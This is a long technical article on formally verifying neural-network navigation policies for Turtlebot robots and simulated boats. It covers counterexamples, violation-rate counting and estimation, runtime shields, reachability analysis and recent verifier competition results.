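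For comparison, the designers of an image-recognition benchmark in the 2026 verification competition tried 1,000 starting points with 100 steps each before concluding that a counterexample was hard to find. Several modern verifiers begin with a gradient search and attempt a proof only if the search fails. This makes sense because a quick search finds a counterexample for many unsafe networks.

### The physical robot

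Amir and colleagues also took policies that had failed verification and ran them on a physical Turtlebot. They report that these policies showed the unwanted behaviour, and they published a video with some of the results. The trials show that some of the failures also happen outside the simulator.

However, the team doesn't say how many policies or trials this involved. The physical results therefore don't provide a collision rate or show what share of the 778 rejected policies would have failed in normal use. They also don't show that the two remaining policies were safer on the physical robot. One could test that by running those two and a random sample of the rejected policies through the same courses, with the number of runs fixed in advance.

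### From one counterexample to a crash

A counterexample proves that a failure is possible but does not show how often it happens. Suppose a network breaks a rule only in a region that covers a twentieth of the range of each of its nine inputs. That region is $(1/20)^9$ of the input space, or about two parts in a trillion. A billion random tests would have only a 0.2% chance of hitting it, but a complete solver would report SAT, just as it would for a network that broke the rule on half of all inputs.

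So a policy can succeed in 96% of episodes and still fail all three collision properties. To tell merely imperfect policies from dangerous ones, researchers need to estimate the share of inputs that break the rule.

The readings in a counterexample may also never occur together in practice. In the Turtlebot queries, every lidar reading can vary independently of the others. Seven posts at the right distances could recreate almost any combination, but an office may contain nothing similar. A robot that usually turns away 40 cm before an obstacle will also rarely be 15 cm in front of one, so its response at 15 cm may never matter. It could matter, though, if a person stepped in front of the robot or put a box down that close to it.

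Verifiers can account for such limits only if someone writes them into the precondition. This is difficult for a robot meant to work in unfamiliar places, and if an assumption is false in some situation, the proof guarantees nothing there.

### What the proofs leave out

The 28 policies that passed all three collision checks may still cause collisions, even in the situations the rules describe, because the team counted a violation only if the score for "forward" exceeded the others by a margin, which they call *slack*. For each algorithm, they chose a margin larger than 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best scores in ordinary driving: 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO.

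The robot takes the command with the highest score, however small its lead. A PPO policy that prefers "forward" by 4 points in front of an obstacle will drive into it but still pass the check. If the scores are logarithms of relative probabilities, as is usual with PPO, a lead of 4 points means that even the randomised version would choose "forward" more than 96% of the time. UNSAT here therefore rules out only strong violations, so at least 752 policies could collide, and possibly more.

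Many walls are missing from the property too. If the robot faces a flat wall 15 cm away, the beams 30 degrees to each side have to travel

$$\frac{15}{\cos 30^\circ} \approx 17.3 \text{ cm}.$$

The query for an obstacle directly ahead requires all other readings to be at least 20 cm, so it excludes this case. If the robot faces a wall head-on, the query applies only when the wall is between 17.3 and 18.5 cm away. Otherwise, it mostly covers narrow objects such as table legs. The team set the 20 cm limit to make sure that the robot had room to turn, but a proof of this property doesn't show that the robot will stop in front of a wall.

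Changes in the robot or its surroundings can make the rule inadequate. The distance of 18.5 cm assumes that a forward command moves the robot 5 cm. If a slippery floor or a new motor increases this to 7 cm, a forward command given 19 cm from an obstacle takes the robot to 12 cm, which is too close for its body to fit, so it crashes even though the network obeyed the rule. An obstacle that moves 2 cm closer during the step has the same effect. If the lidar reads 20 cm too long, an obstacle 15 cm away produces a reading of 35 cm, and the rule doesn't apply.

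A more flexible property can link the command to the distance. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for a robot that can choose any speed. If $d$ is the distance ahead and $v$ is the network's output for forward speed, the rule is

$$0.015\, v \le d - 0.17.$$

At a distance of 18 cm, $v$ can be at most about 0.67. For a robot that travels farther at the same output, one could replace 0.015 with a larger number and rerun the check. The study sets similar rules for obstacles to the left and right, but cautions that together they don't guarantee absolute safety, because the robot can move in too many ways.

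### Faster verifiers, larger networks

The Turtlebot results date from 2022, and the networks were tiny even by the standards of that time. Each had 32 ReLU units and 483 trained parameters. The team had reduced each layer from 64 units to 16 to make verification easier, with little loss in performance.

Verifiers have improved a lot since. The best evidence comes from a yearly competition whose organisers run all the tools on comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams, and the July 2026 competition had 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won overall again by combining better bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main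 track, or 94%, with an average time limit of less than two and a half minutes.

None of the benchmarks described in the 2026 report is a lidar-based navigation policy. The closest is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for deciding which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, about nine times as many units as the Turtlebot's network. When researchers first checked these networks in 2017, some queries took days or never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query. Current verifiers could probably answer the Turtlebot's single-step queries for much larger networks, though a direct test would be better evidence.

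*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes verification as relatively straightforward for small controllers that receive a few processed numbers. It is much harder for controllers that receive camera images. Network size alone can be a misleading guide to difficulty, because the width of the input range also matters. One of the competition's networks has 138 million parameters, but some of its queries change only a single pixel. In the Turtlebot queries, most of the lidar readings could take any value between 20 cm and 1 m.

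A proof may cover only a narrow range of conditions. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for robots that recognise objects indoors, the networks receive colour images of 32 by 56 pixels. The properties to be proved require a network's answer to stay the same when the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A robot driving at 0.5 m/s covers 0.01 mm in 20 microseconds, so proving such a property does not show that the robot will recognise a chair as it crosses the room.

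Some training methods make image networks easier to verify but don't solve the problem. In tests on six networks trained this way, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to answer 5% of 60,000 queries within 1,000 seconds each. For the hardest network, it failed to answer 14%.

### Mistakes by the verifier

A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, NeuralSAT had 94 and a new tool called Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared the counterexamples.

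Some tools return UNSAT without a proof. SobolBox, for example, samples many inputs, estimates the range of outputs, and reports UNSAT if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

Rounding is another problem. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an input very close to the boundary may break the rule on one machine but not on another. The organisers now recalculate every counterexample with a fixed version of the same software. UNSAT results have no equally simple check yet, though Ladner and colleagues hope future competitions will require tools to supply proofs. Until then, anyone who needs a reliable UNSAT result for a robot should run at least two independent verifiers.

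### Verifying only the part that matters

Separating the safety decisions from the rest of the system can keep verification manageable. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) does this for a Stretch 2, a wheeled household robot. The verifier checks only a small safety module and a *shield* (a component that blocks unsafe commands), which receive 11 lidar distances between 0 and 3 m.

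The team moved the policy and its shield from simulation to the physical robot without retraining or reverifying them. They removed isolated faulty lidar readings and capped distances at 3 m to keep the inputs within the verified range. This keeps the proof about the module valid, but the readings can still be wrong. For example, a glass door that the lidar doesn't detect looks like 3 m of open space.

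The physical test took place in an area of only 2.5 by 1.8 m, and an external tracking system supplied the robot's position. The test shows that a verified module can run on real hardware, but not yet how the robot would perform in a crowded building or with worn motors.

The queries described so far concern single decisions or turns on the spot. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) also covers methods that follow a policy over several steps. For example, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) calculates all the commands a TurtleBot3 might give when its readings are slightly wrong, then checks where those commands would take it.

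### Policies with memory

Memory helps a robot deal with hidden currents and moving walls, but it makes verification much harder. The memory's contents affect the command, so a query has to specify which contents are possible.

An interval for each memory unit is too crude. Suppose one unit is high when a current pushes the boat east, and another is high when it pushes the boat west. Both range from 0 to 1, but they are never high at the same time. Separate intervals still allow both to be high at once, so the verifier may return a counterexample with a history that can't happen. Another approach is to link one copy of the network for each past step, as in the Turtlebot's loop queries, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

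Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give up on absolute proofs and estimate how often a policy would choose an unsafe command. Their method, RNN-ProVe, has four steps:

1. During training, it records which memory contents occur in each situation.
2. It uses the records to train a second network, a classifier that separates possible memory contents from impossible ones.
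3. For the situation under test, it generates up to a million random memory contents and discards those that the classifier considers impossible.
4. It passes the rest to the policy together with the current observation and counts how often the policy picks a command that leads to a collision.

The tests used robots moving around small grids with fixed obstacles. The table shows the share of unsafe choices, averaged over ten policies per grid. The exact method uses the same kind of classifier but calculates the share instead of estimating it from samples. The last column gives the maximum error at 99% confidence.

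| Grid | Memory units | Exact method | Random memory, no classifier | RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.0 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 |

On the smallest grid, ignoring the difference between possible and impossible histories made the policy look about 17 times as dangerous as it was. With the classifier, the estimates were close to the exact results and took a fraction of a second to compute, compared with more than 17 minutes for the exact method on the 8 × 8 grid.

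The estimate for the largest grid can't show that the policy is safe, because the possible error means the true share of violations could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations require far more samples.

RNN-ProVe also works only with discrete situations and observations so far. In a separate task where two robots push a box, it handled 32 memory units per robot, the same number as the boat in the first section has. But the boat's lidar distances are continuous, and extending the method to such inputs is future work.

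Changing conditions also cause difficulty because the classifier learns which memory contents are possible from the histories recorded in training. If the boat has trained only in weak currents, a strong one may produce memory contents that never appeared in those histories. The classifier could reject them as impossible, and the estimate would then leave out the situations that the policy has not trained on.

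## Measuring how much of the input range is dangerous

A SAT result doesn't show how much of the input range is dangerous. The *violation rate* measures this share:

$$VR = \frac{\text{inputs in the range that break the rule}}{\text{all inputs in the range}}.$$

When readings are continuous, the dangerous share of the input range is measured by volume instead of by count. The 2021 boat benchmark included violation rates as well as success rates. In several later studies, researchers tried to compute violation rates faster or use them to make robots safer.

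### Three rules for the boat

Marchesini and colleagues wrote three rules for the small boat on simulated waves:

1. If an obstacle is near on the left, go straight or turn right.
2. If an obstacle is near on the right, go straight or turn left.
3. If there are obstacles near on both sides, go straight.

The rules apply wherever the target is. Lidar readings run from 0 to 1, and an obstacle counts as near if the reading is below 0.24 to the side or 0.35 ahead. The team chose these limits so that a boat at top speed can still turn away from a fixed obstacle. They didn't report the lidar's range, so the limits can't be converted to metres.

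None of the three rules covers an obstacle straight ahead. The limit of 0.35 apparently only defines when the way ahead counts as clear. A network could therefore satisfy all the rules and still steer the robot into a rock in front of it.

The two versions of the boat also have to pass different tests. With seven commands, the network satisfies the first rule if the left turns score lower than the other commands. With continuous motor speeds, the left motor must run faster than the right by more than a constant $k$, so the boat has to turn right, and going straight breaks the rule. The team doesn't publish the value of $k$.

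To compute the rates, Marchesini and colleagues divided each range into small boxes and checked every box with interval arithmetic. If the result for a box was unclear, they divided it again. The boxes don't depend on one another, so a computer can check many in parallel.

The table shows average violation rates for the three training runs with the highest success rates, all with mutated copies and averaging:

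| Rule | Seven commands (Rainbow): runs 1 / 2 / 3 | Continuous speeds (PPO): runs 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the left | 9.3% / 5.3% / 0.0% | 1.3% / 1.3% / 1.3% |
| Obstacle on the right | 3.0% / 4.1% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.0% / 0.7% |
| Obstacles on both sides | 7.1% / 6.9% / 3.4% | 3.6% / 6.3% / 3.1% |

The Rainbow networks differ most on the first rule, from 9.3% to 0.0%, although the team had chosen them all for their high success rates. Success rates alone gave no reason to prefer the third run. The PPO networks have lower percentages on most rules, but their rules differ from Rainbow's, so this doesn't show that PPO is safer.

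It is unclear how many networks each average includes. The text first refers to the best ten per run, but the table's caption and a later passage give the number as five. The three runs are also the best three of ten, so the table doesn't show how much violation rates vary between ordinary training runs.

### Moving water and memory

The inputs to these rules are lidar distances and the target's position. They don't include waves or currents, which is a serious gap in a benchmark about moving water, because the rules test the network's command but not its effect. Suppose a rock lies to the boat's left and a current is pushing the boat towards it. A network that commands "straight" obeys the first rule, but the boat still hits the rock. Even the run with a violation rate of 0.0% could fail this way.

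The rates also depend on what the network's memory contains, and Marchesini and colleagues don't say which values they allowed. If they set the memory to zero, the results describe only the first moment of a run. If they let every unit take any value, the results include histories that can't happen. Including such histories greatly inflated the violation rate in Marzari and Marchesini's grid tests.

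### A check before every command

The boxes in which a network breaks a rule can also help while the boat is driving. Marchesini and colleagues proposed the following check:

1. Before deployment, store all boxes that violate a rule.
2. In every control cycle, search the list for a box that contains the current readings.
3. If there is one, don't carry out the network's command.

The search always took less than 0.09 seconds on their computer, which leaves little room in a 0.1-second control cycle. The networks compute about 60 commands a second, or one every 0.017 seconds, so a slow search followed by the network's calculation could take up to 0.107 seconds, longer than the control cycle. Running the two at the same time would solve this, since the search needs only the readings. But at top speed, the boat can still travel 27 cm during a 0.09-second search.

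The proposal doesn't specify which command the boat should carry out instead, and the team reports no test drives with the check switched on. Memory also complicates the check, because the same readings can lead to different commands at different times, so a list of boxes computed for one state of the memory may be wrong for another.

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, built and tested a system of this kind. They recorded the readings that led to collisions during training, then searched the surrounding ranges for more dangerous inputs. A correction layer uses the resulting regions while the robot drives. It relies on a *control barrier function*, $h$, which is positive as long as the robot is safe:

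$$h = \lVert p - p_{\text{obs}} \rVert^2 - d_{\text{safe}}^2, \qquad \dot{h} + \alpha(h) \ge 0.$$

Here $p$ is the robot's position, $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the obstacle's position and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required distance. The second condition lowers the maximum speed at which the robot can approach an obstacle as it gets closer. If the policy's command would violate this condition, the layer changes the commanded speeds by the smallest amount needed to satisfy it.

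In simulation, the corrected policies had no collisions in 100 runs, whether they controlled a Turtlebot3 among fixed obstacles or a boat subject to drift, sensor noise and outside disturbances. On a physical Turtlebot3, the layer reduced the collision rate from 24.9% to 0% and raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100%.

The physical results come from three policies and ten runs. The number of runs is uncertain because ten runs per policy would make every average a multiple of 3.3%, and 72.7% and 24.9% are not. Even if 30 runs produced no collisions, the true collision rate could be almost 10%.

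Marzari and colleagues didn't test the layer without the stored dangerous regions, so it is also unclear how much those regions contributed. The layer keeps its distance from every obstacle it detects and uses a model of how the robot moves, which may be enough to prevent most collisions without them. The published formula for $d_{\text{safe}}$ also looks wrong, since the required distance increases as the robot moves away from a dangerous region.

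### Counting by splitting the range

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) showed how to compute a violation rate exactly with an ordinary verifier. For any part of the input range, the algorithm uses the verifier to check whether any input breaks the rule and whether any input obeys it. The whole part is safe if no input breaks the rule, and dangerous if no input obeys it. If some inputs break the rule and others obey it, the algorithm cuts the part in half and repeats the checks on each half.

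Consider a policy with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, both between 0 and 1. A rule forbids driving forward anywhere in this range, but the policy drives forward whenever $a + b \ge 1$. The true violation rate is 50%. The first two cuts divide the square into quarters:

- Where both inputs are below 0.5, their sum is below 1, so this quarter is safe.
- Where both are at least 0.5, the policy always drives forward, so this quarter is dangerous.
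- The other two quarters contain both kinds of input and need more cuts.

At this point, the algorithm has bounded the rate between 25% and 75%. Cutting each mixed quarter into four squares narrows this to between 37.5% and 62.5%. Every further round halves the undecided area. After seven rounds, the 128 squares still undecided lie along the diagonal and cover 0.8% of the range.

The algorithm stops at the smallest step between input values. Marzari and colleagues used steps of 0.01 in their two-input example, which gives $101 \times 101 = 10{,}201$ possible inputs. The network broke the rule on 8,951 of them, a violation rate of 87.7%.

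The problem is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With $n$ inputs, a boundary that crosses the whole range passes through at least $2^{k(n-1)}$ boxes after $k$ rounds. After seven rounds, that is at least 128 boxes for two inputs and $2^{112}$, or about $5 \times 10^{33}$, for the boat's 17 inputs.

A better algorithm probably won't remove this difficulty entirely. Finding one violation is *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast for every network. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting all violations is *#P-complete*, which means it is as hard as counting every solution to a logical formula. Computer scientists consider that harder still. In their tests, exact counting took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 ReLU units. With five inputs, it didn't finish in 24 hours.

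### Estimating the rate

Marzari and colleagues therefore also developed an approximate method, CountingProVe:

1. Try to count the violations exactly, but give up after a fraction of a second.
2. If the count didn't finish, sample some inputs that break the rule. Cut the range so that about half of them lie on each side, and toss a coin to decide which side to keep.
3. Repeat until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count.
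4. Use the violation rate of this piece, $VR_{\text{piece}}$, to estimate the rate for the whole range:

$$\widehat{VR} = 2^{s-\beta}\; VR_{\text{piece}} \prod_{i=1}^{s} \alpha_i,$$

where $s$ is the number of cuts, $\alpha_i$ is the share of the range kept at cut $i$, and $\beta$ is a small safety margin.

For example, suppose three cuts keep 33%, 50% and 40% of the range. The final piece then covers 6.6% of the original range. If 60% of that piece is dangerous, its violations cover about 4% of the original range. Each cut discarded about half of the violations, so the method doubles that figure for each cut, multiplying it by eight in total. With $\beta = 0.02$, the estimate is 31.2%.

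The guarantee holds even if the cuts are uneven. Every violation has a 50% chance of surviving each coin toss, so the estimate averages exactly $2^{-\beta}$ times the true rate. It therefore exceeds the true rate with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The method makes $t$ estimates and keeps the lowest, which is too high only if all of them are. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, the chance of this is at most $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%.

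This gives a lower bound on the violation rate. Counting the inputs that obey the rule gives an upper bound in the same way. Each bound holds with 99.2% confidence, so both hold with at least 98.4% confidence, slightly less than the 99% that Marzari and colleagues report for the interval.

| Network | Exact count | Interval from CountingProVe | Time for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 20.8% after 234 minutes | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 minutes |
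| 5 inputs | no result in 24 hours | 8.4% to 13.2% | 122 minutes |
| 10 inputs | no result in 24 hours | 74.3% to 77.2% | 300 minutes |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (one ACAS Xu network) | no result in 24 hours | 2.4% to 5.2% | 240 minutes |

Plain random sampling would probably do better on all four. To estimate a rate to within $\epsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$, it is enough to try

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

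inputs drawn evenly from the range. Marzari and Marchesini use the same formula for policies with memory. An error of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires about 26,500 inputs, however many inputs the network has. The resulting interval is two percentage points wide, narrower than any in the table.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) compared sampling with formal computation on ten navigation policies saved at random points during training. The formal tool, ProVe, gave an average violation rate of 76.5% after 157 seconds. Sampling 10,000 points gave 76.2% in 0.06 seconds, and sampling 100 points gave 76.0%.

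Sampling can't prove that the violation rate is zero, and it needs far more inputs when violations are rare. One solution, used in a 2024 study of dangerous inputs, is to estimate the rate first and run a complete verifier only if the estimate is below 1%. A sampled rate also doesn't show where the dangerous inputs are, and a runtime check needs that information.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) presents ε-ProVe, a method that approximates the safe regions themselves. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) aims for a more compact description, with statistical guarantees on how pure each region is and how much of the input range the regions cover.

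Such guarantees work like the earlier calculation for a clean driving record. If 459 random inputs from a box all obey the rule, then at least 99% of the box is safe, with 99% confidence. The remaining 1% may still contain a violation. Someone who checks 1,000 boxes this way should expect some of these guarantees to be wrong, unless the method corrects for the number of boxes.

### From a violation rate to errors on the water

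Marzari and colleagues note that a violation rate can be read as the probability of breaking the rule if the inputs are drawn evenly from the range. Marchesini and colleagues describe the boat's violation rates as upper bounds on the real probability of unwanted behaviour, but this is true only if the boat's readings are also spread evenly over the range.

Suppose the boat spends 2% of its steps near an obstacle on its left, and the network's violation rate there is 9.3%. If the readings are evenly spread, the chance of an error per step is

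$$0.02 \times 0.093 = 0.00186,$$

or about one error in 538 steps. At ten commands a second, that is one every 54 seconds.

Real readings cluster in small parts of the input range. For example, a straight jetty on the left, parallel to the boat, produces readings that increase steadily from the side towards the front. Six independent random readings fall in this order once in 720 times, so jetty-like patterns make up at most 0.14% of the range. Yet they are the only ones a boat encounters while travelling along a jetty. The network could fail on all of them and still have a violation rate close to zero.

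The same violation rate of 9.3% is thus compatible with very different numbers of errors:

| Share of the boat's readings near obstacles that fall in the dangerous part | Average time between errors |
|---|---|
| 9.3%, as with evenly spread readings | 54 seconds |
| 60% | 8 seconds |
| 0.1% | 83 minutes |
| 0% | no errors |

Errors also cluster in time, because a boat moving slowly along a jetty gets nearly the same readings for several seconds. Each command lasts a tenth of a second, so if errors come in runs of 20, an average of one error in 538 steps means one run every 18 minutes. A single wrong command may do no harm, but 20 in a row could easily cause a crash.

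A change in the water alters how often the policy makes errors without changing its violation rate, so measuring that rate once can't show the difference in errors. If a current pushes the boat towards the rocks so that it spends 10% of its steps near them, the frozen policy in the first example makes an error every 11 seconds instead of every 54.

Newer methods try to account for how likely the inputs are. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) divides the inputs into regions that are entirely safe or entirely dangerous and adds up their probabilities instead of their volumes. The total for the safe regions is a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, and 1 minus the total for the dangerous regions is an upper bound. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*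 (2026) bounds the share of whole trajectories that violate a safety constraint. For a boat, either approach would need new data when conditions change, since a new current changes which readings and trajectories are likely.

A violation rate also counts all violations equally, whether the robot turns slightly or sharply towards a rock. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) proposes grading violations by severity, since some may be acceptable.

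### Starting next to the dangerous inputs

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues tested whether violations lead to collisions in practice. They trained simulated Turtlebot 4 robots with PPO and used ProVe to find inputs on which each network broke a safety rule. They then started the robots in states close to these inputs and let them drive.

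The last column of the table shows a control experiment, in which the other networks started close to the dangerous inputs of network 0:

| Network | Violation rate | Collisions in ordinary tests | Collisions when starting near its own dangerous inputs | Collisions when starting near network 0's dangerous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 2% | 23% | – |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
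| 3 | 2.1% | 1% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1% | 19% | 1% |

In the control, the other networks handled network 0's dangerous starting positions about as well as ordinary ones, so the collisions mostly reflect weaknesses of the individual network rather than positions that are difficult for any network, such as those close to a wall. Checking one network therefore reveals little about another, even if both come from the same training procedure.

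The violation rate did not reliably predict how often a network collided near its dangerous inputs. Network 4 had the lowest rate but collided there almost as often as network 2, which had the highest. With another algorithm, TD3, collisions near dangerous inputs did rise with the violation rate. Four networks had violation rates of 1.0%, 2.1%, 4.5% and 6.5%, and collided in 12%, 19%, 26% and 34% of runs that started near dangerous inputs. In ordinary tests, each of the four collided in only 1% to 2% of runs.

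A simpler task gives further evidence against reading the violation rate as a probability. Networks steering an agent around a grid with randomly placed obstacles broke the rules on 0.05% to 0.09% of the inputs, but none collided in about 120,000 test steps each. If a tenth of these steps were next to an obstacle and the inputs were evenly spread, a network with a violation rate of 0.05% would be expected to make about six errors, with only a 0.25% chance of making none. When the agents started near dangerous inputs, they collided in 1% to 2% of runs.

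Corsi and colleagues also found that the dangerous regions moved during training. Versions of a network saved over its last 60 updates performed about equally well but had dangerous inputs in different places. Further training to fix one dangerous region may therefore create another.

Larger networks had higher violation rates. For the Turtlebot, the average rose from 1.7% with two layers of 32 units to 4.6% with six layers of 256. Each average covers only four networks, and the rates for the smaller sizes varied widely, so how the rate changes between these two sizes is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to prefer small networks, which are also easier to verify. The type of unit made no consistent difference.

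### Penalising violations during training

Sampling is fast enough to estimate violation rates while a policy is still learning. In the 2023 study, Marchesini and colleagues used the estimate as a penalty. An ordinary collision cost doesn't show whether the policy would also fail in similar situations. Their method works as follows:

1. The program looks for safety rules that cover the robot's current state. For example, if the front lidar reading is below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the robot must not drive forward.
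2. It samples inputs from the ranges of these rules and passes them through the policy.
3. It deducts the share of forbidden decisions from the reward.
4. If the robot collides in a state that no rule covers, the program creates a temporary rule that forbids the same command in a small range around that state.

With the penalty, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) - Z\right],$$

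where $Z$ stands for the penalty.

The team trained Turtlebot3 policies in simulated areas 4 m square. In the most informative tasks, the robot could drive through obstacles, so a collision had a cost but didn't end the episode. This tempts the policy to take short cuts through them. The final test took place in a new area, 6 m square, with fixed and moving obstacles. The last column divides the average cost by the average number of goals:

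| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| PPO with a collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| PPO with a violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 |

The robot reached more goals at a lower cost with the violation penalty than with the collision penalty. PPO-Lagrangian had about the same cost but reached only a third as many goals. Even the best method had more than two units of collision cost per goal, so the penalty didn't make the robot safe.

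Some of the improvement may come from the timing of the penalty, since a rule can apply as soon as the robot gets close to an obstacle, before it touches anything. A simple penalty for short lidar readings, like the one Jestel and colleagues used, might have a similar effect, but Marchesini and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison.

They also used ProVe to check the trained networks. With moving obstacles in training, the total violation rate for the three main rules was 30% lower with the violation penalty than with the collision penalty. With fixed obstacles, the difference was only 8%, small compared with the variation between training runs. Collisions on the test course fell by much more than that, which again suggests that a network's violation and collision rates can change by very different amounts.

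The method depends on someone writing suitable rules, which Marchesini and colleagues say is difficult if the robot's dynamics are unknown. If a worn motor later makes the robot turn more slowly, the penalty will have trained the policy to keep the wrong distance. The team also ran the policies on a physical Turtlebot3, but published only a video, without collision rates.

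## Testing the network and the robot together over many steps

A robot can crash even if its network chooses an acceptable command at every step, because the outcome also depends on how the robot moves and what pushes it. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* shows how little checking single decisions may reveal. For each state along a recorded drive, the researchers bounded the commands that a small lidar policy could give if every input were off by up to 0.01. They tried nine commands from that range in a simple motion model and counted the state as safe if none caused a collision before the next command. This took 2.5 seconds per state.

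| Measure | Simulation | Physical robot, 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
| States counted as safe | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Success rate | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collision rate | 1.7% | 8.0% |

The collision rate rose almost fivefold while the share of safe states stayed the same. The team attributes the lower success rate partly to delays in carrying out commands, which the motion model doesn't include. Even in simulation, a higher share of safe states didn't always mean fewer collisions. A policy trained without a safety constraint had 98.4% safe states and collided in 15% of runs, while another method, RCPO, had 97.4% and collided in 4%.

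### Every state the robot could reach

To include the robot's motion, researchers write the whole loop as

$$\text{next state} = f(\text{state}, \text{command}, \text{disturbance}).$$

The function $f$ describes the platform dynamics, and the disturbance covers effects missing from $f$, such as a current or a slipping wheel. The *reachable set* after $t$ steps contains every state the robot could be in at that step, given where it may start and how large the disturbance may be. If none of the sets up to step $T$ touches an obstacle, the robot can't crash within $T$ steps. If the policy has memory, the state must include the memory's contents.

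Suppose a robot drives up to a wall. At distance $d$, the policy moves it forward by $0.5d - 0.15$ metres, and a disturbance $w$ shifts it as well:

$$d' = d - (0.5d - 0.15) + w = 0.5d + 0.15 + w.$$

Without a disturbance, the robot would settle 30 cm from the wall. It starts between 1.0 and 1.2 m away, and the possible distances in metres are:

| Step | $w$ within ±0.1 m | $w$ within ±0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
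| 0 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 1.00 to 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.68 | 0.18 to 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.21 to 0.59 | 0.04 to 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.16 to 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.73 |

With the smaller disturbance, the lower bound keeps falling but never drops below 0.1 m, so the robot is safe for any number of steps. With the larger one, the robot can hit the wall at the fourth step. For a disturbance of up to $W$, the lower bound approaches $0.3 - 2W$, so the proof holds up to $W = 0.15$ m. If a newly polished floor raises the disturbance from 0.1 to 0.2 m, the proof no longer applies.

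### How false alarms arise

The sets in this example are exact because the state is a single number and the rule is simple. For a neural network and a robot with several state variables, programs usually compute a larger set that is certain to contain the true one, so they can raise false alarms, just as checks of single decisions can.

For example, a program might use interval arithmetic to bound the distance and the forward movement separately. At the first step, the distance is between 1.0 and 1.2 m and the movement is between 0.35 and 0.45 m. The program combines the shortest distance with the longest movement, although the policy moves that far only when the distance is 1.2 m. With $w$ within ±0.1 m, the program gets a lower bound of 0.45 m for the next distance instead of 0.55 m. This error carries into later steps and grows, so after three steps the computed lower bound is −0.41 m,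 although the robot can't be closer than 0.21 m.

According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods for networks in a control loop often had large errors of this kind. Newer programs reduce these errors by tracking how the command depends on the state and by splitting the starting area into small pieces.

### The 2026 ARCH competition

An annual competition at the ARCH workshop shows what such programs can handle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, published in July, for four programs and 12 benchmarks.

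In one benchmark, a simulated robot starts somewhere in a square 20 cm wide and must navigate around a fixed obstacle 1 m wide to be in a goal area after 6 seconds. It gets a new command every 0.2 seconds, so the proof covers 30 decisions. The organisers provide two networks, each with two layers of 64 ReLU units. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the standard network. Each training update for the robust network used a set of possible states instead of a single state.

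| Program | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved in 412 s | proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved in 135 s | proved in 22 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result listed | proved in 33 s |

The training method greatly affected how much work it took to verify the network. CORA took about 180 times as long on the standard network as on the robust one, although they are the same size. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting area into 640 pieces for the standard network but only 25 for the robust one.

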